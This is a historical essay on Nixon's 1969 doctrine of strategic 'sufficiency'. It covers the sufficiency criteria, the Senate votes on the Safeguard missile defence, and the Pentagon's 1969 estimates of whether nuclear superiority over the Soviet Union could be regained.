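
It is harder to say whether 460 would be too few. The missile submarines would still be at sea, so the United States could lose more than half its ICBMs and still retaliate with devastating force. Nixon seemed to be thinking along these lines on 18 June, when he asked how anyone could talk of a Soviet first strike if the United States could maintain 30 percent assured destruction. Laird replied that the country would have to remain reliant on bombers. The criterion does not specify whether each part of the force must survive or only the force as a whole. Nixon took the more demanding view in his 1971 report, writing that a threat to the land-based missiles' survival would not be acceptable.

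The crisis criterion deals with leaders who think war may be coming anyway and must weigh the harm from striking first against the risk of being struck. Suppose a war does the Soviet Union F units of harm if it strikes first and S units if the United States does, and that there is no harm if neither attacks. If Soviet leaders put the probability of an American attack at p, the expected harm from waiting is pS, so they have an incentive to strike whenever F is smaller than pS. If F is 60 and S is 100, they have that incentive once they think an American attack is more than 60 percent likely.

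American forces could therefore meet the retaliation criterion by making F terrible and still fail the crisis criterion because S was worse. The incentive to strike first would disappear, however likely war seemed, only if F was at least as large as S, so that the Soviet Union saved nothing by going first. The United States could raise F by protecting its own missiles and bombers. But its choices also affected S, because American missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet weapons in their silos would make waiting worse for the Soviet Union. Taken literally, the crisis criterion was a reason for the United States to limit its own counterforce weapons.

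Nobody at the 18 June meeting drew that conclusion. When Nixon asked Wheeler whether a one-year halt in MIRV testing would bother him, Wheeler said it would. He valued MIRVs because they could hit more targets, and he expected Minuteman III to be accurate. Laird insisted that the Soviets could not read the American programme as a threat to their silos. Nixon said that "first strike, counterforce can be an asset".

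The third criterion, the comparison of losses, was the easiest to calculate, and the United States may already have been failing it. At the midpoints of the war planners' February estimates, a nuclear exchange would kill about 105 million Americans and 66 million Soviets. Midpoints are not forecasts, but most people would consider a gap that large significant.

The comparison also gives strange results. American forces would meet the criterion if a war killed 100 million people on each side, but not if it killed 10 million Americans and 5 million Soviets. Protecting more Americans and preparing to kill more Soviets would count equally toward meeting it.

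Nixon set no percentages here or in the retaliation criterion, and Kissinger disliked the one associated with McNamara. At the Review Group meeting in June, Smith, defending his proposal for a comprehensive freeze, said that American retaliatory capability would remain above 40 percent if the Soviets cheated by adding 300 ICBMs. If they cheated by adding 500 ABM interceptors for area defence, it would fall to 35 percent, which was "still above the magic McNamara figure". Kissinger answered that this was one figure he would like to abolish. Smith agreed that it was unfortunate to concentrate on that number alone, and the Joint Chiefs' representative, Major General Royal Allison, said that such calculations left out how a war was fought and whether military targets were hit.

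They were right that one number could not describe a nuclear war, but Smith had just shown that a number could help someone who wanted to limit weapons. If 25 percent was enough and the forces could manage 35 percent after massive Soviet cheating, the United States had a good deal more than it needed, which nobody could prove without a figure.

Officials still had to estimate deaths to compare losses, and they soon disputed the method. On 31 October Packard told the interagency group preparing for SALT that the fatality estimates were not consistent with the actual war plan. Another participant said many people thought the computer underestimated deaths. Packard replied that officials knew this, but he was not sure the calculations included every factor. The White House's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1969), written only weeks before the talks with the Soviet Union opened, records the exchange.

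The comparison suited those talks well because both countries could pass it. If each expected to lose about as much as the other, neither would suffer significantly more. The United States could therefore pursue this goal without asking the Soviet Union to accept a worse outcome, as seeking relative advantage would have required. The goal was close in substance to the parity that Rogers had said the country did not need.

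The fourth criterion was the only one that required the government to deploy a particular kind of weapon. A country with no missile defence would fail it however many missiles it had. Nixon also gave up the goal of defending the population against a large Soviet attack, since the criterion called for protection only against small or accidental ones. This followed from Packard's conclusion in May about damage limitation. The criterion did not define "small" or "low level", and a defence that met it one year might fail later. Packard had told the council in February that area defence would give early protection against a primitive Chinese force, but that penetration aids, which help warheads get past interceptors, would defeat it.

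China also complicated the definition of sufficiency, because if American forces were just sufficient to deter the Soviet Union, there might be none left to deter anyone else. In another study order, *U.S. Nuclear Policy in Asia*, Nixon had officials examine what a strategic capability against China would mean for that definition.

The most serious omission from Nixon's criteria was the one the Chiefs kept raising, an attack larger than an accident but less than all-out. If the Soviet Union destroyed a few Minuteman bases and spared the cities, the United States could still devastate Soviet society, but the Soviets could devastate American society in return. The council's staff had recognized this problem in "Basic Issues," which gave American forces three objectives: assured destruction, stability in a crisis, and deterrence of disarming attacks that were less than all-out. Nixon's criteria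 covered the first two but had no separate provision for the third.

Nixon's complaint about massive retaliation was fair in one respect. The sufficiency criteria did not commit him to answer a limited attack with an unlimited one, but they did not require planners to prepare any other response.

### Allies, limited attacks and Soviet fears

Nixon dealt with some of these gaps in his annual reports to Congress on foreign policy. In the first, issued on 18 February 1970, he reused a sentence from "Basic Issues" that described the overriding purpose of American strategic forces as "political and defensive". They were to stop any other country from using "strategic military superiority" to dictate to the United States or its allies. The goal was now to deny superiority to the Soviet Union rather than to obtain it for the United States. The sentence also included allies, whom the criteria of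 June 1969 did not mention.

A year later, Nixon gave sufficiency two meanings in the part of his 1971 report headed *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. In the narrow military sense, it meant enough force to deter an attack by the threat of damage. In the broader political sense, it meant enough force to prevent others from coercing the United States and its allies. A country is coerced if it gives in to a threat, so American forces could fail the broader standard without anyone firing a missile. If West Germany made concessions to Moscow because it no longer trusted the American guarantee, American forces would be insufficient by that standard, even if they could still destroy the Soviet Union.

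Nixon concluded that a president should not be limited to responding with the mass killing of enemy civilians, especially if that was likely to bring nuclear attacks on Americans. He wanted plans and command systems that would allow a response suited to the provocation. He also rejected planning based solely on a "finite--and theoretical--capacity to inflict casualties", which answered, at least on paper, his own objection of June 1969. He did not explain how many weapons would be enough to prevent coercion, and he probably could not have, because the answer depended on what German and Soviet leaders believed about American resolve.

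The other addition was a limit on American forces. Their numbers, characteristics and deployment should not give the Soviet Union reason to think they were meant for a disarming attack, one that would destroy its ability to retaliate. As evidence of good faith, Nixon pointed out that the United States had chosen to harden silos and deploy missile defences rather than add missiles and bombers, and that its MIRVs lacked the combination of numbers, accuracy and explosive power needed to threaten Soviet land-based missiles.

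Soviet planners had some reason to doubt the last point. At the June 1969 meeting, Nixon had asked Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, whether the multiple warheads the Soviet Union was testing were a first-strike weapon. "Oh, yes sir, it is," Helms replied. According to the same exchange, the Soviets did not need such a weapon to attack cities. A Soviet analyst could have said the same about Minuteman III. The Americans had another use for their extra warheads, getting past Soviet missile defences, but Moscow could also say that its own were meant to get past American defences.

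The two additions also conflicted. To protect allies from coercion, the United States needed a believable threat to use nuclear weapons in a war that had not yet reached American soil, and the most believable targets were military ones. But the better it became at hitting those targets, the more its forces would appear to threaten a disarming attack. Poole thinks the Joint Chiefs certainly liked the promise to allies and probably did not like the limit. Two months after the report, the Pentagon's draft planning guidance included both additions alongside the original four criteria, with no rule for choosing between them.

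In February 1971 Nixon also told Congress that he was pursuing sufficiency "rather than strategic superiority". He wrote that small numerical advantages no longer had much military relevance, and that trying to gain large ones would start a pointless arms race, since both sides would almost surely spend whatever it took to maintain a balance. This was a change from January 1969, when he had told reporters that sufficiency would satisfy his guideline for superiority.

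### A good word to use in a speech

When someone asked Packard, who had run the review, what sufficiency meant, he replied, "It's a good word to use in a speech," and said that beyond that "it doesn't mean a God-damned thing". Krepon quotes the remark in his Arms Control Wonk essay but does not date it.

Packard's description fairly fits the word as Nixon used it in January 1969. Neither listeners who wanted superiority nor those who thought it meaningless had reason to object to the word. The criteria Nixon set out in a top-secret memorandum in June had more content, because a real force could fail them. A force of only vulnerable missiles and bombers would have failed, as would an excellent submarine force without missile defence. But because the memorandum was secret, people who knew the term only from speeches could easily have agreed with Packard.

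The criteria defined what the country needed much more clearly than what it could give up. A general who wanted 500 more missiles could claim that they increased confidence in retaliation or made the likely casualties on the two sides more equal. Only the crisis criterion and the later promise not to threaten a disarming attack gave clear reasons to stop building, and both depended on a judgement about Soviet fears. Packard's remark was therefore partly true even of the full definition, since two officials could accept every word of it and recommend very different forces.

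That vagueness was useful to Nixon. Krepon argues that the administration used sufficiency to mollify hawks while it pursued agreements with the Kremlin. Negotiators could point out that the United States no longer claimed a right to be ahead, and Nixon could assure the Senate that the country would always have enough, without admitting that the Soviet Union was now its equal. Announcing parity would have forced him to defend it before he had any agreement to show for it, while insisting on superiority would have left him with nothing to offer Moscow.

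The Joint Chiefs' behaviour gives some support to this view. They still wanted superiority, but by asking for a fifth criterion they were arguing about what sufficiency should include, and no longer about whether to adopt it. They could hardly have ignored a presidential decision, but Packard had told the Review Group in May that there were "no real" problems between the Chiefs and his office over strategic forces, and that the main disputes were about conventional ones.

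The agreement was shallow, and Nixon still faced opposition later. Krepon writes that both defenders and critics of the SALT accords complained to the administration. Because nobody had defined how much was enough, each side could also accuse the government of choosing the wrong amount. In 1971 Nixon reported that officials were still studying the number and type of forces that sufficiency required. Many scientists and some senators had been saying since 1969 that the United States already had far more than it needed.

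## The case that less was enough: minimum deterrence and the Senate fight over missile defence

This position, which strategists call minimum deterrence, holds that a country needs only a small force with a second-strike capability. For the United States in 1969, that meant mainly its missile submarines. Doubling its land-based missiles would not help the Soviet Union find those submarines, so the United States would not need to respond. Building more than the minimum would do harm, because the other side would fear for its own ability to retaliate and build more in turn.

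Sufficiency began from the same premise, but Nixon also wanted comparable losses, a light missile defence and land-based missiles that could survive an attack. Kissinger called minimum deterrence fashionable at MIT and Harvard, but he was not recommending it. Nixon dropped the option at that February meeting, although he added that the review should look at "those options". He also complained that the intellectual community was "getting hysterical" about missile defence, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes.

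### Scientists and senators

Much of the view's authority came from scientists who had worked for the government. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, said that defence against thermonuclear attack was impossible. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both long been involved in developing American nuclear weapons, argued in Scientific American that China could get past the missile defence then planned. The Federation of American Scientists said that at current levels of weaponry "there can be no such thing" as nuclear superiority.

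Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, put all these opinions into the Congressional Record (1969) on 6 August 1969. He told the Senate that the two superpowers had stockpiled the equivalent of 15 tons of TNT for every person on earth, and asked, "How much is enough?" Using the president's word, he said the country already had a "sufficiency" of arms almost beyond comprehension.

Most senators on Nelson's side were more cautious. John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, led the opposition to the new missile defence with Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat. Cooper boasted of America's "vast superiority" of 4,200 warheads to 2,200 and reassured colleagues that the bill he wanted to amend would pay for Minuteman III, MIRVs and Poseidon. A strict believer in minimum deterrence would have opposed those too. Senator Edward Brooke of Massachusetts came closer to that position in 1970, when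 he sought to freeze MIRV testing because MIRVs threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate. Pry and Hostyn (2010) quote his testimony in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80*.

The Senate's votes on missile defence therefore tested only part of the theory, because a senator could think the existing forces were enough for now without wanting to give any of them up.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

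The missile defence began as Sentinel, a light system that McNamara had approved in 1967. Packard (1969), in *Amendments to FY 1970 Defense Budget (NSSM 23)*, explained how it would work. Large radars would detect missiles up to 2,000 miles away. A Spartan interceptor would then attack the incoming warheads above the atmosphere with its own multi-megaton warhead, which was lethal at up to 30 miles. A few Spartan sites could cover the whole country, but decoys could confuse them. Sprint, a smaller and faster interceptor, would launch only after the decoys had burned up in the atmosphere, so it could protect only a small area around its base.

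Sentinel would have had 16 Spartan sites, many near cities, and cost about $6 billion. It was meant mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. The Pentagon estimated that 25 Chinese ICBMs would kill 11 million Americans without Sentinel and almost none with it, and that 75 would kill 23 million without it and 1 million with it. China did not yet have an operational ICBM, and American intelligence expected it to have about 20 by 1975.

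Packard considered turning Sentinel into a defence of 25 cities against the Soviet Union for $11 to $12 billion. He expected the Soviets to respond with more and better missiles until the cities were as vulnerable as before. He preferred to protect the forces that would retaliate because, he told the council on 5 March, deterrence required "only a fraction of your force".

This was very nearly the argument for minimum deterrence, and Vice President Spiro Agnew noticed that if a fraction was enough, it was hard to justify paying to protect more. "Don't we have enough with Polaris and the bombers?" he asked. Laird answered that Polaris could not destroy Soviet missiles, according to the Office of the Historian. His answer works only if the United States needed to destroy them. A believer in minimum deterrence would say it did not, since the submarines could already make an attack suicidal.

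Senator Henry Jackson drew out the best reply to that belief at a 1972 hearing, which Pry and Hostyn reproduce. He asked William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the SALT delegation, about a president who had lost the land-based missiles and could only fire submarine missiles at Soviet cities. Van Cleave called this "an intolerable situation" and doubted that the president would fire. Minimum deterrence depends on Soviet leaders never testing whether the president would. If they do, it offers the president very little, especially if they have spared American cities.

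Packard's revised plan had about 12 sites. He moved them away from the big cities, except Washington, and placed them to cover the Minuteman fields and bomber bases. He added radars in southern California and northern Florida to look for submarine-launched missiles, which could arrive within 3 to 15 minutes. The Pentagon estimated that 30 percent of the bombers on alert would survive a surprise submarine attack in fiscal 1976 without the defence, and 95 percent with it. But with so little warning, the officer in charge would probably need advance permission to fire nuclear interceptors without asking the president.

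Kissinger urged Nixon to approve the plan, but the analysis he sent him was lukewarm. Kissinger (1969), in *Modified Sentinel System*, reported that the new version made "no real change" to the defence of Minuteman, since Sentinel had already put sites in four of the fields. Even the highest Soviet threat that American intelligence expected could not destroy the Minuteman force for most of the 1970s. None of the Joint Chiefs wanted to start a substantial defence of it yet. The paper called the option of defending Minuteman later "an insurance policy" and said a decision on it was not yet essential.

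The same paper warned that two groups supported the plan for opposite reasons. One wanted only to protect the deterrent, while the other, which included some of the Chiefs, hoped to add a defence of the cities later. The location of the radars would show which group had won, because a radar more than about 50 miles from a city could not guide the Sprints needed to defend it.

On 5 March Gerard Smith, who was to testify in Congress the next day, asked if he could say that nobody was considering a heavy defence of the cities. Nixon told him to leave that more ambitious plan "hanging out there a bit" so that the administration could be seen to come down from it.

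Nixon announced the new system on 14 March. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4 of the President of the United States* (1969), he called it a safeguard against a Chinese attack, the growing threat to the American deterrent, and an accidental or irrational Soviet launch. The system became known as Safeguard. Nixon said that even a heavy defence of the cities would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead and would look like preparation for a first strike. He had also rejected building more missiles and bombers, because that might escalate the arms race. Work would begin at two Minuteman bases, and the government would review the programme each year based on the threat, the technology and any arms talks. He predicted a very close vote.

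### Would it work, and would Moscow respond?

The opponents' main technical argument was that any defence has a limited number of interceptors, and the attacker can count them and build more warheads. Nelson said that nobody disputed this. Kissinger had told Nixon in his paper that such criticisms were "generally correct", and that the administration could claim to stop only accidental launches, early Chinese attacks, surprise attacks on bombers and very limited attacks on Minuteman.

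Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican who had run an electronics business, concentrated on the radar. Each site would depend on a single missile site radar costing $150 million or more, and even the smaller Soviet SS-11 could destroy it. The Soviets would then not need to overwhelm the interceptors. Percy also pointed out that nobody had assembled or tested the complete system, and that cost estimates ranged from $8 billion to $40 billion. Kissinger's paper noted that exploding Spartans might also blind the system's own radars and knock out Minutemen on their way to the Soviet Union, a problem the senators did not raise on 6 August.

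Jackson replied with a list of eminent scientists who had been wrong. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, had said in 1949 that intercontinental rockets would be hopelessly inaccurate. Less than three weeks before this debate, NASA had landed men on the moon using a method Wiesner had opposed. Jackson named nine scientists who supported Safeguard, among them Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Freeman Dyson, and said that a country able to walk on the moon could make the system work.

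His list shows that experts can be too pessimistic about engineering, but it does not answer the argument about numbers, because NASA had no opponent adding decoys while it designed the rocket. His evidence about Soviet forces was more relevant. He reported that the Soviets now had considerably more than the 230 SS-9s Laird had cited in May, had tested three warheads on the missile, and were building eight missile submarines a year. This made the threat to Minuteman more plausible, although it also meant more warheads for Safeguard to stop.

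Gale McGee, a Wyoming Democrat, argued that building Safeguard unnecessarily would waste several billion dollars, while failing to build it if it was needed could be fatal. McGee, a former professor, admitted that he would probably be crusading against the system if he were still on campus. His argument is persuasive only if building the system would do no harm beyond wasting money. Opponents thought the Soviet Union would respond with more weapons, leaving both countries less safe.

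Safeguard's opponents had one very good piece of evidence in the American response to Soviet missile defence. The Soviet Union had put 72 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States had spent billions of dollars on offensive weapons to get past them. Nelson expected Moscow to respond to Safeguard in the same way. John Stennis of Mississippi, who managed the bill for the Armed Services Committee, could not believe that anyone would regard a purely defensive weapon as aggression. But even if Soviet planners did not consider Safeguard aggressive, worry about whether their warheads would get through was enough reason to want more.

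The reaction theory had a weakness too, since the Soviet build-up had continued after the United States stopped adding silos.

### The votes of 6 August

The result was in doubt from the start. According to Poole, White House staff polled the senators before the announcement and concluded that the plan would lose. On 30 June the Canadian ambassador told his government that the Armed Services Committee had approved deployment by 10 votes to 7, and he guessed that the full Senate might split 51 to 49 (summarised in the University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*).

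The table shows how the opposition grew and then stalled. Its earliest vote comes from *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

| Date | Amendment | Effect if passed | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Cooper | No ABM money from a construction bill before July 1969 | 34–52 |
| 6 August 1969 | Smith, first version | No money for Safeguard, even for research | 11–89 |
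| 6 August 1969 | Smith, second version | The same ban, but research on other missile defences could continue | 50–50 |
| 6 August 1969 | Cooper–Hart | Research could continue, but no deployment | 49–51 |
| 7 August 1969 | McIntyre | Safeguard could go ahead without buying operational missiles | 27–70 |
| 12 August 1970 | Cooper | No money for additional Safeguard sites | 47–52 |

The Senate had debated the Cooper–Hart amendment for weeks. According to Voteview, it would have let the Pentagon spend the money on research and development away from the proposed missile sites, but not on deploying an ABM system or acquiring or preparing land for one. Cooper argued that this would cause little delay, since nobody could install any part of Safeguard in the coming fiscal year. Nixon had said in March that a year's delay would postpone the first site from 1973 to 1975.

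Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, wanted to stop Safeguard altogether. When her first amendment failed, Cooper and Hart's supporters feared they would lose without her, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. They persuaded her to offer a second version. It still banned research, testing and procurement for Safeguard "or any part or component of such system", but it exempted work on "any other advanced antiballistic missile system".

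Senators then spent much of an hour arguing about what this meant. Spessard Holland of Florida said it would remove $400.9 million of Safeguard research money that Cooper and Hart would have kept. Percy asked Smith whether engineers could still redesign the radar and test Sprint and Spartan, and she said they could. John Tower of Texas wondered whether the Senate should just change the system's name. Holland had the better reading of the text, since Sprint and Spartan were components of Safeguard, but Smith's answers would have given the Pentagon an excuse to continue the work under another heading. Poole says both narrowly defeated amendments would have left research alone. That was true of Cooper–Hart, but true of Smith's only if one accepts her interpretation.

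Smith's amendment needed a majority, so the tie defeated it. Agnew, who had questioned the system in March, also voted against the amendment, making the count 50 to 51. Cooper and Hart's own amendment then lost by two votes. The vote they lost was probably Smith's, since Time reported that she would not support any money for Safeguard, even for research.

One more vote could have passed Smith's amendment, but Safeguard might still have survived, because the House also had to act and Time expected it to approve the system much more easily. The day after the vote, Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire offered a compromise that would have allowed research and other purchases to go ahead without operational missiles. The Senate rejected it by a wide margin, according to Voteview.

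### Money and bargaining

The opponents came so close to winning that they showed Nixon how little he could ask for. If a $6 billion defence of the deterrent survived by a single vote, a city defence at twice the price had almost no chance. Pressure to cut spending also came from Safeguard's supporters. Harry Byrd of Virginia spoke for the system on 6 August and said in the same speech that he wanted to cut $2 billion from the bill. Jack Miller of Iowa protested that defence would take 8.1 percent of national output, down from 9.5 percent fifteen years earlier, but Nelson and others wanted the money for cities, schools and cleaner rivers.

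Laird had this mood in mind when he kept changes to the nuclear programme to a minimum. He also cut purchases of the FB-111 bomber, and the Pentagon trimmed its defences against Soviet bombers, partly because Congress demanded savings. Sufficiency was easier to defend in these conditions than superiority would have been, because it gave the administration a reason not to ask Congress for more.

Pry and Hostyn go further, writing, with a citation to Kissinger, that Nixon and his advisers decided before the inauguration that they could not "bulldoze" their defence programme through Congress, and that they chose the word "sufficiency" to reduce opposition there. They also argue that congressional beliefs about arms control dominated the government's preferences during the 1970s. That overstates Congress's influence in 1969 and 1970, when it funded MIRVs, Poseidon and the first two Safeguard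 sites. Packard cited Soviet submarines, rather than opposition in the Senate, when he told the council that dominance was nearly impossible.

The critics did not accept sufficiency as a concession either. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, knew the criteria for sufficiency only from press reports, but he told a Senate subcommittee in 1970 that they could become "protective umbrellas for unchecked strategic expansionism".

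If the opponents had won and kept winning, the United States would have failed to meet the fourth criterion of sufficiency, which Nixon had adopted six weeks before the vote.

Nixon had another reason to keep Safeguard. Poole writes that Nixon and Kissinger thought an ABM programme could become the Soviets' main incentive to reach an agreement in SALT. Nixon did not want to advertise this, and told the council in February, "Leverage is real, but talking about it would make it unreal." But Jackson told the Senate that Moscow would not limit its own missile defences if the Americans abandoned theirs first, and that the two sides might agree on a ceiling. Fred Harris of Oklahoma thought deployment would make an agreement much harder, and that the Soviets already had reasons to want one, including border clashes with China and demand for consumer goods at home.

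The talks opened in November 1969 with Safeguard already approved, and the 1972 ABM Treaty set a ceiling of the kind Jackson had suggested. Harris was wrong if he expected Safeguard to prevent a deal. It is harder to tell whether the Soviets would have signed without Safeguard, because the other reasons Harris gave also applied.

The SALT negotiations also protected Safeguard from budget cuts. Congress provided $892.4 million for the first two sites, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana. In August 1970 it was still willing to pay for more, though the margin in the Senate was only five votes, according to Voteview. That month a government working group studied the effects of White House cuts to strategic spending. A cut of $600 to $700 million would reduce the planned sites from twelve to eight and might leave the country unable to limit the damage from a small attack. A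 cut of $2 billion would leave four sites and put the survival of Minuteman in doubt. On 11 September Nixon decided that strategic programmes should show "no visible reductions" until SALT was resolved, and he took $3 billion from conventional forces instead.

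## Whether superiority could be regained: the Pentagon's 1969 calculation

Holding strategic spending steady would not bring back the lead the United States had in 1962. In the spring of 1969 the Pentagon calculated what a serious attempt to regain it might achieve, and on 16 May Packard sent Kissinger the result in a short memorandum, the Department of Defense's *National Security Study Memorandum 3 (Strategic Part)* (1969). According to a cover note to Packard, no other office needed to clear the memorandum, so he did not need the Joint Chiefs' agreement.

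According to Poole, the April working group had sketched eighteen possible nuclear forces and sorted them into five categories. Packard's memorandum compared the two most ambitious categories with the programmed force, meaning the weapons already in the government's plans. Both had more offensive missiles and missile defence than the programmed force, and both would keep American losses low if the United States struck first. Category I also had enough missile defence to reduce losses considerably if the Soviet Union struck first and aimed at cities.

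The first table compares all three with the high end of American intelligence agencies' projections for the Soviet force in 1978. It assumes that the Soviet Union would not react to what the United States built.

| No Soviet response | Category I | Category II | Programmed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet population killed in retaliation | 50% | 45–50% | 40% |
| Soviet industry destroyed in retaliation | over 70% | over 70% | 65% |
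| American deaths if the US strikes first | under 10 million | under 30 million | 90 million |
| American deaths if the Soviets strike first | 55–75 million | 80–140 million | 140 million |
| Average annual cost | $18–21 billion | $15–19 billion | $15 billion |

For the American first strike, the analysts aimed every US missile at Soviet weapons and left the defences to deal with whatever the Soviets could still launch. For the Soviet first strike, they assumed Moscow would try to make American deaths exceed Soviet deaths by as much as possible.

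These figures gave the Chiefs a strong case. Category I would save at least 80 million American lives if the United States struck first and 65 to 85 million if the Soviet Union did. Even the most expensive version would add only $6 billion a year, or 40 percent, to the strategic budget.

The larger forces added much less to the power to retaliate, because the existing force was already so destructive. On 30 May Gerard Smith sent Kissinger the *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), an interagency study of arms control options. It estimated that after a Soviet first strike the current American force could kill 43 percent of the Soviet population by blast alone. Acting alone, the ICBMs could kill 39 percent, the bombers 30 percent and the submarine missiles 29 percent. These figures add up to far more than 43 percent because the three forces would be hitting many of the same cities.

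### The Soviet response

The review then repeated the calculation assuming that the Soviet Union would react, which was unusual for the time. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on American estimates, found that analysts almost never recognised that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to something else. They treated Soviet intentions and forces as given and leaned towards the most plausible worst case.

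A working group on foreign reactions said Moscow might respond by adding missiles on land and at sea, with more MIRVs and better accuracy than the intelligence agencies had projected, as well as bombers, air defences and missile defences. The second table shows the larger American forces against one such response, but still shows the programmed force against the original projection.

| After a Soviet response | Category I | Category II | Programmed force, no response |
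|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet population killed in retaliation | 40–50% | 40–45% | 40% |
| Soviet industry destroyed in retaliation | over 65% | over 65% | 65% |
| American deaths if the US strikes first | 60–130 million | 105–145 million | 90 million |
| American deaths if the Soviets strike first | 145 million | 140–145 million | 140 million |

Almost all the benefit of the extra spending was gone. If the Soviet Union struck first, about as many Americans would die with the larger forces as with the programmed one. If the United States struck first, Category I might do somewhat better than the programmed force or a good deal worse, and Category II would do worse even in its best case.

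A simple example shows why a Soviet response could undo so much. Suppose the Soviet Union has 2,000 warheads, an American first strike destroys 80 percent of them, and missile defences stop 70 percent of the rest. Then 120 get through. If the Soviets use MIRVs to triple their warheads, and put enough missiles on submarines for 40 percent of the warheads to survive, 720 get through the same defence. To keep its losses low, the United States has to destroy or intercept nearly every warhead, because even a modest fraction of the Soviet force could do heavy damage.

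To recover the advantage, the United States would have had to respond in turn, and the Soviets could then have responded a second time. Packard estimated that more American missile and air defences could cost another $1 billion to $6 billion a year, bringing the strategic budget to between $19 billion and $23 billion. The upper figure was about 50 percent more than the programmed force would cost.

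The working group concluded that the Soviets had the technology and money to offset a major American effort, and Packard thought it "highly likely" that they would. They would see larger American forces as a severe threat to their deterrent and possibly as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. The United States would then face a bigger Soviet arsenal and worse relations with Moscow, and might be less able to limit damage than if it had built nothing extra.

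### How much depended on Soviet behaviour

Packard's second table favours the programmed force because only the larger forces face the Soviet response. The comparison is fair if American restraint would keep the Soviet Union from building those extra weapons. If Moscow meant to build them anyway, as the Chiefs suspected, the programmed force would face them too. An American first strike would then presumably leave more than 90 million Americans dead, and Category I, with its heavier defences, might be the better choice. Packard gave no figures for this case.

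The Soviets also had reason to react to the programmed force. According to Smith's report, its MIRVs and missile defences might persuade them to expand. A week after Packard's memorandum, Kissinger (1969) gave Nixon figures in *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals* that show why. Against the same high projection for 1978, the United States would save 32 million Americans in a crisis by striking first instead of second. By the standard of the study he was summarising, the balance was unstable if either side could save more than 20 to 30 million people that way. A Soviet planner who made the same calculation would have wanted more missiles even if Nixon never built Category I.

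Kissinger noticed a similar mismatch in the analysis of arms agreements. Officials had used projections made months earlier for Soviet forces without an agreement, but recent judgements of the worst the Soviets could do within its terms for forces under one. This made agreements look more dangerous than they might have been, much as Packard's table may have made the larger forces look less useful than they were.

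The probability of a Soviet response also matters. Suppose that, in a war the United States starts, Category I leads to 10 million American deaths if the Soviets have not responded to it and 95 million, the middle of Packard's range, if they have. If the probability of a response is r, expected deaths are 10 + 85r million, which stays below the programmed force's 90 million until r reaches about 94 percent. For Category II, using 30 million and 125 million deaths, the break-even probability is about 63 percent.

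Someone who counted only the deaths in a war could therefore prefer Category I even if they believed a Soviet response was very likely. But the larger force might also make war more likely. Smith's report argued that once a country has weapons that look designed for a first strike, each side will more readily assume in a crisis that the other is about to attack. If the chance of a Soviet response is 80 percent, Category I lowers expected deaths in a war from 90 million to 78 million. A rise of about 15 percent in the likelihood of war would cancel that gain, even without counting the extra billions of dollars.

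Both tables also describe a single year, so they leave out any period between the American build-up and the Soviet response, when the United States would have had a real lead. They could not account for later American gains in accuracy and submarine tracking, which made a first strike more promising than it looked in 1969.

Packard's figures show that the United States could not count on being better off with the larger forces. The outcome also depended on what the Soviet Union did, and American planners could find no force that would change that. The figures do not prove that the larger forces would have left the United States worse off, and Packard wrote only that they "could".

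### Whether Moscow could be outspent

Packard's memorandum estimated the cost of the American forces but not the cost of the Soviet response. This left it open to the Chiefs' objection that Moscow might give up under the economic strain, since readers had no figures to check the working group's claim that Moscow could afford to respond.

Kissinger's memorandum put the average yearly cost of the high Soviet projection for 1969 to 1978 at $10.9 billion with a small missile defence and $12.4 billion with a large one. It put the American programmed force, including the first phase of Safeguard, at $15.85 billion a year. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, strategic forces would be roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as heavy a burden on it. The Chiefs were right that the competition would hurt Moscow more, but their argument also depended on the Soviet leaders finding that burden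 intolerable.

Yet their own chairman's representative sat on the steering committee for Smith's report, and every member approved the text. The report said the United States was unlikely to have a confident ability to limit damage. It also said that attempts at a first-strike capability would "merely raise the ante of the game" and that the two countries were about equally able to meet that ante.

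Soviet construction supported this view. By the report's count, the Soviet Union had between 228 and 290 ICBM launchers and between 208 and 256 submarine missile launchers under construction in mid-1969, on top of those in service. American forecasts kept rising. In February 1970 the Chiefs cited a projection of 1,302 to 1,805 Soviet ICBM launchers by 1979, which Poole describes as a marked increase over the previous year's. In the same plan they relied on an estimate from Army studies that 28 Safeguard sites would hold American deaths to 15.4 million in 1978. That estimate depended on the forecast of the Soviet force, which had changed a great deal in twelve months.

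Washington was under financial strain too. When Packard recommended one or two more Safeguard sites in December 1969, he warned that "we may not be able to keep pace" with the Soviet threat on the money available. The limited defence he was discussing would have cost far less than Category I.

Later evidence partly supports the Chiefs on the size of the burden. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defence, from 6 to 8 percent to 11 to 13 percent, mainly because it had overrated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories. But the Soviet Union had carried this heavier burden while it caught up with the United States in missiles, and it kept building afterwards. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) describes a Soviet programme of strategic modernisation in the 1970s that made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable and helped make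 the arms race particularly dangerous. The Soviet state collapsed in 1991, thirteen years after the date in Packard's tables, but it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. To succeed by outspending Moscow, the United States would have had to keep up the effort through many budgets, and even then it might not have removed the weapons.

Evidence on Soviet intentions comes from a study that a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995, based on interviews with former Soviet defence officials. One general recalled a 1972 command exercise in which briefers told the Kremlin's leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former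 Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

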